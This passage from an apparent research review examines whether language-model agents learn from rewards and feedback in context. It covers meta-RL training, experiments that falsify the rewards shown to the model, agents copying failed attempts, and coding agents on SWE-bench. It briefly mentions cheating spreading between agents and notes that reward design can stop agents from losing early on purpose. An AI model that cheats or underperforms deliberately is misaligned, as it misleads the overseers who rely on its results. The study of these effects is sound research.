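| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 1.8 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 21.3 |

After three attempts, LaMer led by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on WebShop. The paper's abstract swaps the MineSweeper and WebShop figures. LaMer's first attempts were worse on MineSweeper and WebShop, as expected of an agent that explores. The untrained model solved 2% to 13% of the tasks within three attempts, and adding Reflexion hardly changed that.

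The comparison in the table favours LaMer, because the GiGPO agent had no memory of its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same kind of memory, its three-attempt score rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, but fell to 74.0% on WebShop. LaMer then led by 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points, respectively. So the GiGPO agent could make some use of a memory it had never trained with, but much less than LaMer could.

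Part of LaMer's remaining lead may come from more varied attempts. Jiang and colleagues sampled many runs of each task and measured the entropy of the resulting distribution, which is higher when the runs differ more. The untrained model's runs varied most and the GiGPO agent's varied least, with LaMer in between. Variety raises the chance that one of three attempts succeeds, even if the agent ignores its memory. Erasing LaMer's memory between attempts and measuring how far the third-attempt score falls would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

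It does include versions that trained with different memories:

| Contents of memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier actions only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

The agent that kept only its reflections did best in every environment. On Sokoban, the agent that kept only its earlier actions did worse than the ordinary agent with no memory. Seeing a record of a failed attempt may lead an agent to repeat it, as Verma found with code.

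The reflections do not always correctly explain what went wrong. In one published MineSweeper run, the model recommends a cell because it is not next to any open cell, then writes that the same cell is next to an open cell showing a 2. The reflection also lists specific cells to open, which could change the next attempt even though the reasoning is wrong.

The tasks also differ in what the agent has to remember. The mines stay in place from one episode to the next, so an agent that hit a mine can avoid that cell, much as the Reflexion agent remembered where the lamp was. Sokoban has no hidden information, so any improvement must come from a better plan, which may be why LaMer's lead was smallest there.

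Some of LaMer's advantage carried over to harder and unfamiliar tasks. When puzzles had more boxes or mines than in training, both LaMer and the agent given ordinary training did worse, but LaMer still led by about 10 points on the hardest version of Sokoban and about 5 on the hardest version of MineSweeper. In ALFWorld, Jiang and colleagues trained on four kinds of household chores and tested on two others. LaMer solved 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. The new chores take place in the same simulated houses as the training chores and use mostly the same commands, so they are a mild test of generality.

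The size of the effect also depends on the model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LaMer solved 20.3% of Sokoban tasks in three attempts, compared with 6.3% for GiGPO. Nearly all of that lead came from better first attempts, since LaMer had already solved 17.6% after one.

### Unfamiliar games

An agent trained and tested on Minesweeper might have learned a procedure that only works for Minesweeper. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training carries over to other games. They used their method, ORBIT, to train models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then tested the models on Maze, where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and Mastermind, where it has to work out a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses.

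The agent plays three episodes with the same hidden map or sequence and keeps the full record in its context. Its reward is the number of episodes it wins. The prompt includes no request for reflections. Lin and colleagues compared ORBIT with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for both.

| Model | Maze, third episode | Mastermind, third episode |
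|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose with each episode in both games, while the ordinary agent's levelled off or fell. This is better evidence of a general procedure than LaMer's results, because the agent could not have memorized how to play either game during training. Mastermind does resemble Wordle, since both involve ruling out possibilities after each guess. Maze does not closely resemble any of the training games, and ORBIT's lead over ordinary training in Maze was only 10 points.

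Lin and colleagues also counted how many new states the agents visited after failing the first episode. The original model visited 1.64, the ordinary agent 4.11 and ORBIT 4.69. Ordinary training increased exploration about four fifths as much as ORBIT did, but it may not have taught the agent to use what it found.

The 14-billion-parameter version of ORBIT matched GPT-5.2 (a strong OpenAI model when the paper appeared) on average over the two games, but it had no control trained in the ordinary way. In the comparison of model sizes, larger models gained most in the third episode and little in the first. Lin and colleagues reported whichever checkpoint did best in the third episode for this comparison, which probably inflates the results a little.

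Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, applied the idea to games against opponents whose strategy the agent has to discover. Their method rewards improvement from one episode to the next:

$$\mathcal{R}_n = R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1})$$

Here $R(\tau_n)$ is the reward for episode $n$, and the reward before the first episode counts as zero. Without discounting, these differences add up to the reward for the last episode. An agent that loses twice and then wins scores −10, −10 and 10, so its differences are −10, 0 and 20, which add up to 10. An agent that wins all three episodes also gets 10, so an agent gains nothing by losing early on purpose. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) trains on code with a related term that rewards improvement across successive versions of a program.

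With Qwen3-4B and equal numbers of episodes per update, MAGE beat a search program at tic-tac-toe 67.2% of the time by the final episode, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. MAGE and GiGPO both reached the theoretical maximum of 65.6% in Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game. On WebShop, MAGE's success rate rose from 66.4% after one episode to 100% after five. By itself, such a rise is weak evidence of learning, because Yang and colleagues count a task as solved if any episode so far has succeeded, so the rate can never fall.

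The comparison of reward schemes is more informative. All the versions played the same series of episodes, but one received no credit from later episodes. It still improved, but ended with lower scores than MAGE. This suggests that credit from later episodes helps beyond practice with a memory.

Yang and colleagues also reran LaMer, and their results conflict with the original paper's. LaMer scored 68.8% on Sokoban and 70.3% on WebShop, below GiGPO's 71.9% and 79.7%. The setups differed, since Yang and colleagues used the model's built-in extended reasoning mode and Jiang and colleagues turned it off. Yang and colleagues may also have tuned LaMer, a competing method, less carefully than Jiang and colleagues did. Even so, the advantage of this kind of training seems to depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

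### Whether ordinary training can do the same

These experiments show that a language model can acquire an in-context learning procedure when the training is designed to produce one. They give little reason to think that ordinary agent training produces one. LaMer and ORBIT used ordinary training as the control, and the agents trained that way improved little from one attempt to the next.

The games also differ from software work in ways that make the procedure easier to learn. The agent finds out for certain whether it succeeded. LaMer's reflection prompt includes a statement that the task was not completed, and ORBIT keeps the outcome of each episode in the context for the next one. A coding agent usually sees only the results of visible tests, which can pass even when the program is wrong. The games also restart cleanly, and most failures come from not knowing a few hidden facts, such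 as the positions of three mines, whereas a program can be wrong in far more ways.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to answer a question using a search engine, reflect, and then search and answer again, without being told whether any of its answers was right. During training, each answer still earned a reward, and earlier attempts received credit for the rewards of later ones. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by a relative 9.2% to 19.3%, averaged over question-answering benchmarks. So this kind of training can work without telling the agent whether its earlier answers were right, provided its context contains other useful evidence, in this case the search results.

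Two other studies suggest that ordinary training can produce at least part of the behaviour. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a small puzzle world in which a key usually opens a chest. In a normal world the key works 80% of the time. In a changed world it never works, and another tool, such as a hammer, does. If 5% of chests have changed, the probability that this one has, after $k$ failures of the key, is

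$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

which gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching becomes the better choice above about 44%, so the best agent tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games in which the player switched tools with exactly these probabilities. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single episodes then changed these figures to 10% and 77%. The models now responded more decisively to evidence within the episode, which earned more reward.

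This worked only if the models already switched often enough. With GRPO, a model learns to switch only from groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switches and wins. When the models rarely switched in time before training, most runs failed to teach them to. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine test rules. It learned to switch for all nine in 53 runs and for some in 19. A run had a 50% chance of success if the original model's behaviour predicted about 35 groups with a winning switch.

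In the successful runs, the models learned a general rule. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching tools at that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. Coding models have been trained on many examples of people changing their approach after an error, so they probably meet the condition for simple responses like this. It is much less clear whether they meet it for more elaborate behavior, such as comparing scores across many attempts. The puzzle models had about 10 million parameters and chose between only two tools.

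In *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to programming, training a 4-billion-parameter model to revise the scaffold code around another model. The model worked from a report on how the current version had performed, and the reward for each revision was mainly the revised scaffold's score. Although the model had trained on single revisions, it kept improving scaffolds over successive rounds. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several documents, a single revision of the original scaffold scored 0.15 on average, while ten rounds of revision reached 0.27. Training on sequences of revisions gave no consistent further gain.

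The surrounding program kept the best of eight revisions in each round, and this filtering helped. But the average ten-round run also beat the best of 80 independent revisions of the original scaffold, so building on earlier versions also helped. If the model can usually make one useful edit and the surrounding program keeps the best version, repeated editing will raise the score, even without a learned reinforcement-learning procedure inside the model.

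### Learning in context compared with learning in the weights

A learned procedure would matter more if adapting in context could work about as well as updating the model's weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using the same model (Qwen3.5-9B), tasks and source of feedback. The 109 tasks came from four environments: bug reports for the Python library xarray, file management through simulated apps, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty database queries.

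The agent works through the tasks of one environment in order. It makes 16 attempts at each task, then adapts and makes another 16 for more experience. Only the first 16 count towards the score, so the experiment measures whether earlier tasks help with later ones. In the context version, the scaffold copies past attempts and their outcomes into the context. In the weight version, GRPO updates a small set of added weights. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded under the selection rule that worked best for context alone. That rule keeps one successful attempt per task until the space runs out.

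| Adaptation | xarray | Files | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone produced more than twice the average gain of weight updates alone. The model had no specific training in learning across a series of tasks, so large gains from past attempts don't require LaMer's kind of training. But the comparison covers only a short period of learning, since each environment had between 21 and 44 tasks and reinforcement learning usually needs far more experience than that.

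The agent doesn't need a procedure for pursuing reward to benefit from past attempts in its context either. The scaffold had already used the grader's verdicts to choose successful attempts, so the agent could imitate them and look up facts about the environment in them. With these attempts in context, it read less of xarray's code and almost stopped consulting the documentation for the simulated apps. On the database tasks, where there was less to reuse, keeping the best attempt from each round, successful or not, gave no improvement over the baseline.

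Past attempts also led the agent to skip checks. On the last database task in one run, it submitted all 16 answers without first testing a query, while the unadapted agent and the one with only weight updates always tested one. All three failed every time, apparently because the grader required a row order that the prompt hadn't specified. On other tasks, skipping checks removed a chance to catch real mistakes.

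Adding GRPO to the context version restored many of these checks, and the agent still saved time on familiar lookups. This resembles the outer loop of meta-reinforcement learning, because GRPO rewarded attempts the model made with its past experience in context. Adding GRPO raised the average under all four rules for choosing past attempts. The gain was 2.2 points with the best rule and 6.3 with one that also kept failed attempts, where the agent had more to learn about which experience to trust.

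## Controlled experiments that falsify or remove the reward shown to the model

An agent that improves when its context includes past attempts may be using the scores of those attempts, or it may need only the attempts themselves. Experimenters can test which by changing only the scores. If the agent is running a learned reinforcement-learning procedure, false scores should stop it from improving or make it worse. The two main studies of models that receive only scores as feedback reach conflicting conclusions about how much the scores matter, and only the later study falsified them.

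### Improvement from bare scores

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary language models can do reinforcement learning in context without special training. The model answers a question and receives a number labelled "Reward", but never a written criticism. The scaffold adds the answer and the number to a record, and the next prompt contains the record, the task and an instruction. In the main version, the scaffold alternates between two instructions, one to give an answer unlike any earlier one and the other to give an answer that can earn a higher reward. In another version, the model chooses between the two.

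One task was the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had 50 tries at each of 100 problems. The same model, prompted separately, produced the scores by rating whether the numbers left after each step could still make 24 (3 for certain, 0 for impossible). Another task was ScienceWorld, a set of 30 science experiments in a simulated building, in which the smaller GPT-4.1 mini received its rewards from the simulator.

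The table compares the loop with Reflexion, independent sampling and Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer. All figures are for the best attempt at each problem.

| Method | Game of 24 (% solved) | ScienceWorld (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 49 | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44 | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47 | 83 |
| Scores in context, alternating instructions | 90 | 88 |
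| Scores in context, model chooses | 84 | 87 |

Selecting the best answer can't explain the gap on the Game of 24, because a correct checker also selected the best answer from the independent samples. In creative writing, an automatic judge preferred the loop's stories to Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons. Results on competition mathematics were more mixed. With extended reasoning switched on, the open model Qwen3-32B solved 80% of the AIME problems with the loop and 83% with Self-Refine.

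The scores in the Game of 24 are unusually informative because each step gets its own. In one of the paper's examples, the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model computed 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6, then 6 + 4 = 10, and the steps scored 3, 3 and 0. These scores show that the first two steps were fine and the last was wrong, so the model only has to replace the addition with 6 × 4 = 24. Such feedback is more like an error message with a line number than a reward in a bandit problem, and the model needs only ordinary debugging to use it.

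Song and colleagues also tested altered versions of the loop. Performance dropped when they set every reward to zero, and when they kept only the last three attempts in the record. A version that asked for different answers and showed no rewards did significantly worse than the full loop. The paper plots these drops without stating their size. In the Game of 24, a reward of zero means that a step has made 24 impossible to reach, so setting every reward to zero falsely marks every good step as a dead end. This false information may have caused some of the drop in the zero-reward version.

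In the most interesting experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had only a score to guide it as it tried to write the abstracts of 30 scientific papers from their titles. The papers had appeared after its training ended. Its reward was this score, ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent samples reached 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46, while the loop rose to 0.59 over 200 rounds. This looks like the pursuit of a surrogate reward, since no message explained which words were right, but the experiment had no version with false scores to rule out another explanation. Recall doesn't penalize extra text, so a model that merged its earlier attempts into one broad abstract would also score higher, even without reading the scores.

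Song and colleagues then tested whether the rewards affect attention inside Qwen3-32B. They randomly assigned rewards of 1 or 10 to earlier stories and measured how strongly each attention head (a component that draws information from earlier text) attended to them. Attention varied significantly with the reward in 597 of 2,048 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 249 attended more to stories with high rewards and 348 to stories with low ones. The rewards therefore affect the model's processing, but this doesn't show that they improve its next answer.

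### False scores

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran a similar loop and falsified the scores. Their main model was Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. It went through 50 rounds on each of 40 problems from HumanEval+ and 40 from MBPP+, and 10 rounds on each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks. A program's reward was the share of unit tests it passed. For the coding problems, each prompt contained up to ten earlier attempts, drawn at random. The table shows what the model would be shown after writing a program that passed 90% of its tests.

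| Condition | Contents of the next prompt |
|---|---|
| True | The program, with reward 0.9 |
| Flipped | The program, with reward 0.1 |
| Random | The program, with a reward drawn from the range of real ones |
| Absent | The program alone |
| No context | Neither program nor reward |

All four conditions with past attempts scored above the condition with no context on all three benchmarks, and their curves were similar. Flipped rewards led to slightly worse results than true ones on the coding problems, so the model was not ignoring rewards completely. But performance still improved with flipped rewards, whereas a procedure that optimized for the reward should have moved towards the worst programs.

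The average results don't rule out a benefit of several percentage points from true rewards, which would matter in practice. On HumanEval+, average scores were 0.037 higher with true rewards than with no rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.056 to 0.130). On MBPP+, they were 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones (interval −0.042 to 0.098).

In this loop, the rewards can also affect which programs the model writes, and therefore what later prompts contain. To prevent this, Kwon and colleagues drew five attempts at each problem and gave the model the same five in every condition. They tested six models on 60 problems, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. They counted an improvement as reward-sensitive only if true rewards led to better results than no context and both kinds of false reward.

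| Model | No improvement | Improved regardless of reward | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Total | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Past attempts helped the stronger models on many more problems, but the number of reward-sensitive problems hardly changed. This suggests that the stronger models benefit more from seeing earlier programs but little from seeing their scores.

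However, the count of 14 probably understates the effect of the reward. If the rewards had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would still come first of three by luck in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, which is 49. The real count was much lower, so many of the pairs must have been ties, perhaps because the model solved the problem completely in every condition. The definition puts ties in the middle column, even though we can't tell whether the reward matters from a problem that is easy in every condition. When the record accumulated over many rounds, up to half of the improvement on MBPP+ was reward-sensitive.

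### The pull of earlier attempts

If the scores do so little, the attempts themselves must do most of the work. Kwon and colleagues measured how strongly an attempt in the context draws the model into writing it again. For an attempt τ at problem q, with a record M of ten attempts, they computed

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\})$$

The first term is the attempt's average log-probability per token when the record contains it, and the second is the same average when the record contains only the other nine attempts. The researchers also generated 500 programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as the attempt. They did this for the lowest-reward and highest-reward attempts in each record.

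| Context | Δ, lowest | Δ, highest | Copies of lowest | Copies of highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| This attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Showing the model its worst program, with no reward attached, raised the program's log-probability per token by 0.416, which makes each token about one and a half times as probable. Adding a true or false reward to the attempts changed this figure by at most 0.058, about 14% as much. The changes were all in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, with a low reward making the program less likely to reappear and a high one making it more likely. But even when its true low reward was shown, the worst program reappeared more than three times as often as it did without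 any context.

The figure of 14% depends on the comparison. For the worst program, the gap between a true label and a flipped one is 0.114, more than a quarter of the effect of showing it. Flipping every reward in the record had a somewhat larger effect than flipping one, moving the figure by 0.078 from its level without rewards. The reward has a weak effect in all of these comparisons.

The position of an attempt mattered more. Moving the best attempt to the end of the context raised the rate of copying from 3.0% to 13.2% in the main results (the appendix gives 14.9%), and adding five extra copies of it raised the rate to 22.8%. Kwon and colleagues take this as evidence that the arrangement of the context matters more than the reward. But the same changes had little effect on the worst attempt, whose rate reached only 3.2% in the last position and 3.5% with extra copies. The model evidently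 distinguished good programs from bad ones. It may have done so from the code itself, or the reward may have more influence when it is recent or repeated. Repeating both tests with flipped rewards would distinguish these explanations.

A little reasoning also seems to help the model favor better attempts. When it wrote a short thought before its program, it copied the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%. Without the thought, the rates were 3.0% and 2.5%. Qwen had little chance to compare rewards before acting in the main experiments, because the standard coding prompt limited its output to code and the ScienceWorld prompt limited it to a single action without explanation.

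Instructions had less effect. Marking every attempt as a failure lowered the share of programs that copied any attempt in the record from about 30% to 27%, and asking for a different approach left it at about 30%. When the model saw no record, 16% of its programs happened to match one of these attempts. Replacing the programs in the record with a written reflection lowered the share to about 12%. This fits the LaMer experiments, where agents that kept only their reflections did best. Copying regardless of outcome may also help explain how cheating spreads between agents.

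Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the same bias towards failed attempts with error messages in place of scores. The experiment measured how likely six small models were to repeat a tool call that had just failed. Among four candidate calls, the failed one had an average probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the context. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the text of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect.

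In a second experiment, on program repair, real Python error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but the program's text had a much stronger effect in the opposite direction. Showing the models a short description of the failure without the failed call removed 76% of the effect on tool calls, so a scaffold can keep the diagnosis and avoid most of the harm. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models within a family copied less, so the results are weak evidence about current coding agents.

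### Shuffled and broken attempts

Kwon and colleagues also tested which features of the attempts help by damaging them. They took ten attempts per task from a completed run and shuffled the middle part of each, spliced lines from different attempts together, or inserted a random token that caused a syntax error. For comparison, they used attempts at a different task, and random code or actions. The table gives the average reward, which can be negative in ScienceWorld because serious mistakes carry a penalty.

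| Contents of the record | MBPP | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts from a completed run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The same, shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The same, spliced | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The same, with a random token | 0.242 | – |
| Fresh independent attempts | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts at another task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random code or actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

Damaging the attempts did not measurably hurt performance. Attempts from a completed run were also no more useful as examples than fresh independent ones, although 50 rounds of reward-guided improvement on the coding problems should have made them so. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the attempts' surface form and relevance to the task, and that their correctness matters little.

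The evidence for relevance is good on MBPP but weak in ScienceWorld, where attempts at another task did about as well as those from the completed run. The conclusion about surface form may also go too far, because damaged code can still contain useful information. One of the spliced programs is meant to compute Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups. It doesn't run, because it uses a variable before defining it, but it still contains the rule for building each row of numbers from the one above, and a competent programmer could recover the algorithm. A shuffled list of actions also shows which objects matter in an experiment.

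### Labels, and larger models

The results resemble an older finding about in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might contain several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a review for the model to classify. Min and colleagues showed in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that replacing the correct labels with random ones barely reduced accuracy on such tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing the range of inputs, the possible labels and the format. Kwon and colleagues argue that rewards work like these labels, and that learning from bare scores is a special case of in-context learning rather than a form of reinforcement learning.

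Kwon and colleagues' result may not hold for larger models. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the examples. Small models mostly kept answering from their prior knowledge, but large ones could follow the flipped labels. If rewards behave like labels, larger models should respond to them more. Kwon and colleagues tested open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial ones, and left models above 100 billion parameters for later work. Song and colleagues used the full GPT-4.1 for the Game of 24, so the difference in models may explain part of the disagreement between the studies.

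Research on laboratory experiments supports the same conclusion. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had models search for genes that produce a certain effect in cells when switched off. In each of five rounds, the model chose 128 genes out of more than 18,000 and then received the results, which the researchers simulated from existing data. This is a harder test of learning from outcomes than programming, because the model can't find mistakes by inspecting its choices, as it can with code.

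Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, chose 265 successful genes across five datasets when shown true results and 270 when shown randomly reassigned results. Claude was choosing genes from its knowledge of biology and learning nothing measurable from the experiments. The results did contain usable information, since a standard statistical method found 148 successful genes in one dataset where Claude found 59.

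*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports a different finding for newer models on a similar task. Removing the labels that marked successful genes lowered the performance of every language model tested, including frontier models. The paper also cites a study by Wainrib and colleagues in which sufficiently capable models benefited substantially from experimental results. Together, these studies suggest that models have become more sensitive to outcomes as they have become more capable, although removing labels and shuffling them are different tests. A model trained specifically to adapt to results still did better than the general language models.

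### Scores and messages

Coding agents usually receive messages as well as a score, and a false message can harm performance much more than a false score. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents true search results, unrelated ones or none, and kept everything else the same. On questions that required several facts, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with true results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with unrelated ones. Qwen2.5-7B, given a calculator, solved 83% of arithmetic word problems with correct outputs, 52% with none and 14% with false ones.

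These agents relied on their feedback so heavily that false search results made them do worse than if they had answered from memory. They could recover once the false information stopped. Qwen scored 44.8 on the questions when all search results were true, and 39.1 when an early false result was followed by true ones. However, a search result supplies facts that go directly into the answer, whereas an agent must work out for itself what a failed test implies.

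In programming, evidence suggests that details in the feedback matter, but this depends on the model. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, asked an agent to write regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The agent solved 90% of 30 tasks within four turns when the feedback included a string that the pattern wrongly accepted or rejected. It solved 23% when told only that there was an error, and 27% when simply asked to correct itself.

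The small models in *Falsification, Not Exposure* gained less. The study took 290 cases in which eight earlier samples had all failed, and gave each method four more tries. The models solved 26 cases when shown the failed program with facts from its execution, 11 when a placebo of the same number of generic bullet points replaced the facts, and 8 when shown the program alone. But they also solved 26 when they started afresh, without the program or the facts, so the facts only offset the harm of seeing the failed program. In a small separate sample, the placebo did better than the facts.

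Models can also make better use of a reward expressed in words than one expressed as a number. In an additional experiment, Kwon and colleagues replaced the ScienceWorld scores with words such as "failure" and "partial success". Flipping these labels noticeably hurt performance, although flipping the numbers had made little difference. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024) found that the content of feedback also mattered in lie detection, where attaching GPT-4's written comments to the wrong examples significantly lowered performance.

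A reflection can also explain which action led to the reward. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), one model reads what happened after each step of a run, including the rewards, and writes advice for that step. The researchers add the advice to the prompt of the model that acts and measure how its action probabilities change. In a small world with a key and a door, the changes closely matched the true advantage of each action after about ten runs, while estimating the advantages by averaging rewards took about 1,000 runs. The method uses the model's existing knowledge of keys and doors, so it does not test learning from reward alone. But it shows that a fixed model can shift towards better actions when the reward comes with an explanation. Kwon and colleagues' main experiments did not include such explanations.

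### Why the RLEF result can also be right

Gehring and colleagues' trained models repaired far fewer errors when the error messages came from unrelated problems. This result can be consistent with the finding that false rewards hardly matter, because the two experiments falsified different things. In RLEF, messages still appeared only after real failures, so a random message correctly indicated a failure but gave the wrong details. Kwon and colleagues falsified the verdict and gave no details. Both results would be expected from a model whose behavior depends heavily on error messages and little on scores.

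The models also differed in training. RLEF's models had been trained to use error messages, while none of Kwon and colleagues' models had been trained specifically to learn from scored attempts in context. Their paper explicitly excludes models with that training from its claims.

The form of the history may also matter. In an RLEF episode, an error message directly follows each failed program, so the model can compare the latest program with its error. Kwon and colleagues gave their models a list of up to ten attempts in no particular order, each followed by its score. To use such a list, the model has to compare programs across the whole context and work out why some scored higher. Kwon and colleagues' finding about the last position suggests that the arrangement affects how much a model uses an attempt.

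Together, these results fit ordinary debugging better than a general procedure for raising a score, because a score alone is little help in debugging. The evidence is weaker for models trained on graded feedback. Kevin's training, for example, encouraged comparing scores much more than Qwen-3.5-9B's likely did.

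## Coding agents in use: recorded runs and runs without code execution

The controlled experiments mostly used small or mid-range models, and many tasks were short programs. A strong agent working on a real repository can read the surrounding code, decide which tests to run and write new ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from Python projects, these agents usually run code many times per task but solve nearly as many problems when they can't run it. Feedback seems to matter more when the task is to make a program faster, because speed is hard to judge by reading the code.

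### What agents do when they can run code

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,000 public runs in which six models each attempted all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The scaffold gave the models only a command line. Its prompt advised them to test edge cases and otherwise left testing up to them.

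| Model | Wrote a test file (% of tasks) | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.2 ranked near the top even though it almost never wrote a test file. This doesn't show that test files are useless, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing solved and unsolved problems is also hard to interpret. When the models wrote test files, they ran them 6.45 times per unsolved problem and 4.82 times per solved one, presumably because hard problems take more work.

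The agents used their test files mainly to see what the program did. Claude Opus 4.5's test files for the problems it solved contained an average of about 5 assertions (automatic checks) and 20 statements that printed a value from the running program. The other four models that wrote many test files also used more print statements than assertions. This looks more like a programmer inspecting a program than an agent trying to pass more tests.

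In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 public runs from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. The runs came from four scaffolds and twelve models. Agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, but this average ranged from 2.0 to 18.7 across combinations of model and scaffold. Tests passed more often late in a run than early. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one scaffold, the pass rate rose from 42% to 72%. The increase is weak evidence of learning from feedback, because agents often begin by running a test that reproduces the bug, and that test should fail until the bug is fixed.

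### Asking for more or fewer test files

Recorded runs can't show what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt. They asked two models that did not already write tests in every task to create at least one new test file per task, and told two models that often wrote tests not to create any.

| Model | Request | Tasks where the model changed as asked | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change (points) |
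|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 |

None of the changes was statistically significant, though the intervals for the last two models extend to a loss of about six percentage points. The reduction in input tokens was much clearer, at 49% for Kimi and 33% for DeepSeek when they wrote no new tests.

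All four models in this experiment still had execution feedback, because they could run the repository's existing tests or type a short check directly into the command line. The experiment therefore measures the value of writing new test files, which could be close to zero even if running code were essential.

GPT-5.2 solved the same number of problems with both prompts, but with the new prompt it solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. Chen and colleagues ran each problem only once with each prompt, and two runs with the same prompt might have differed as much.

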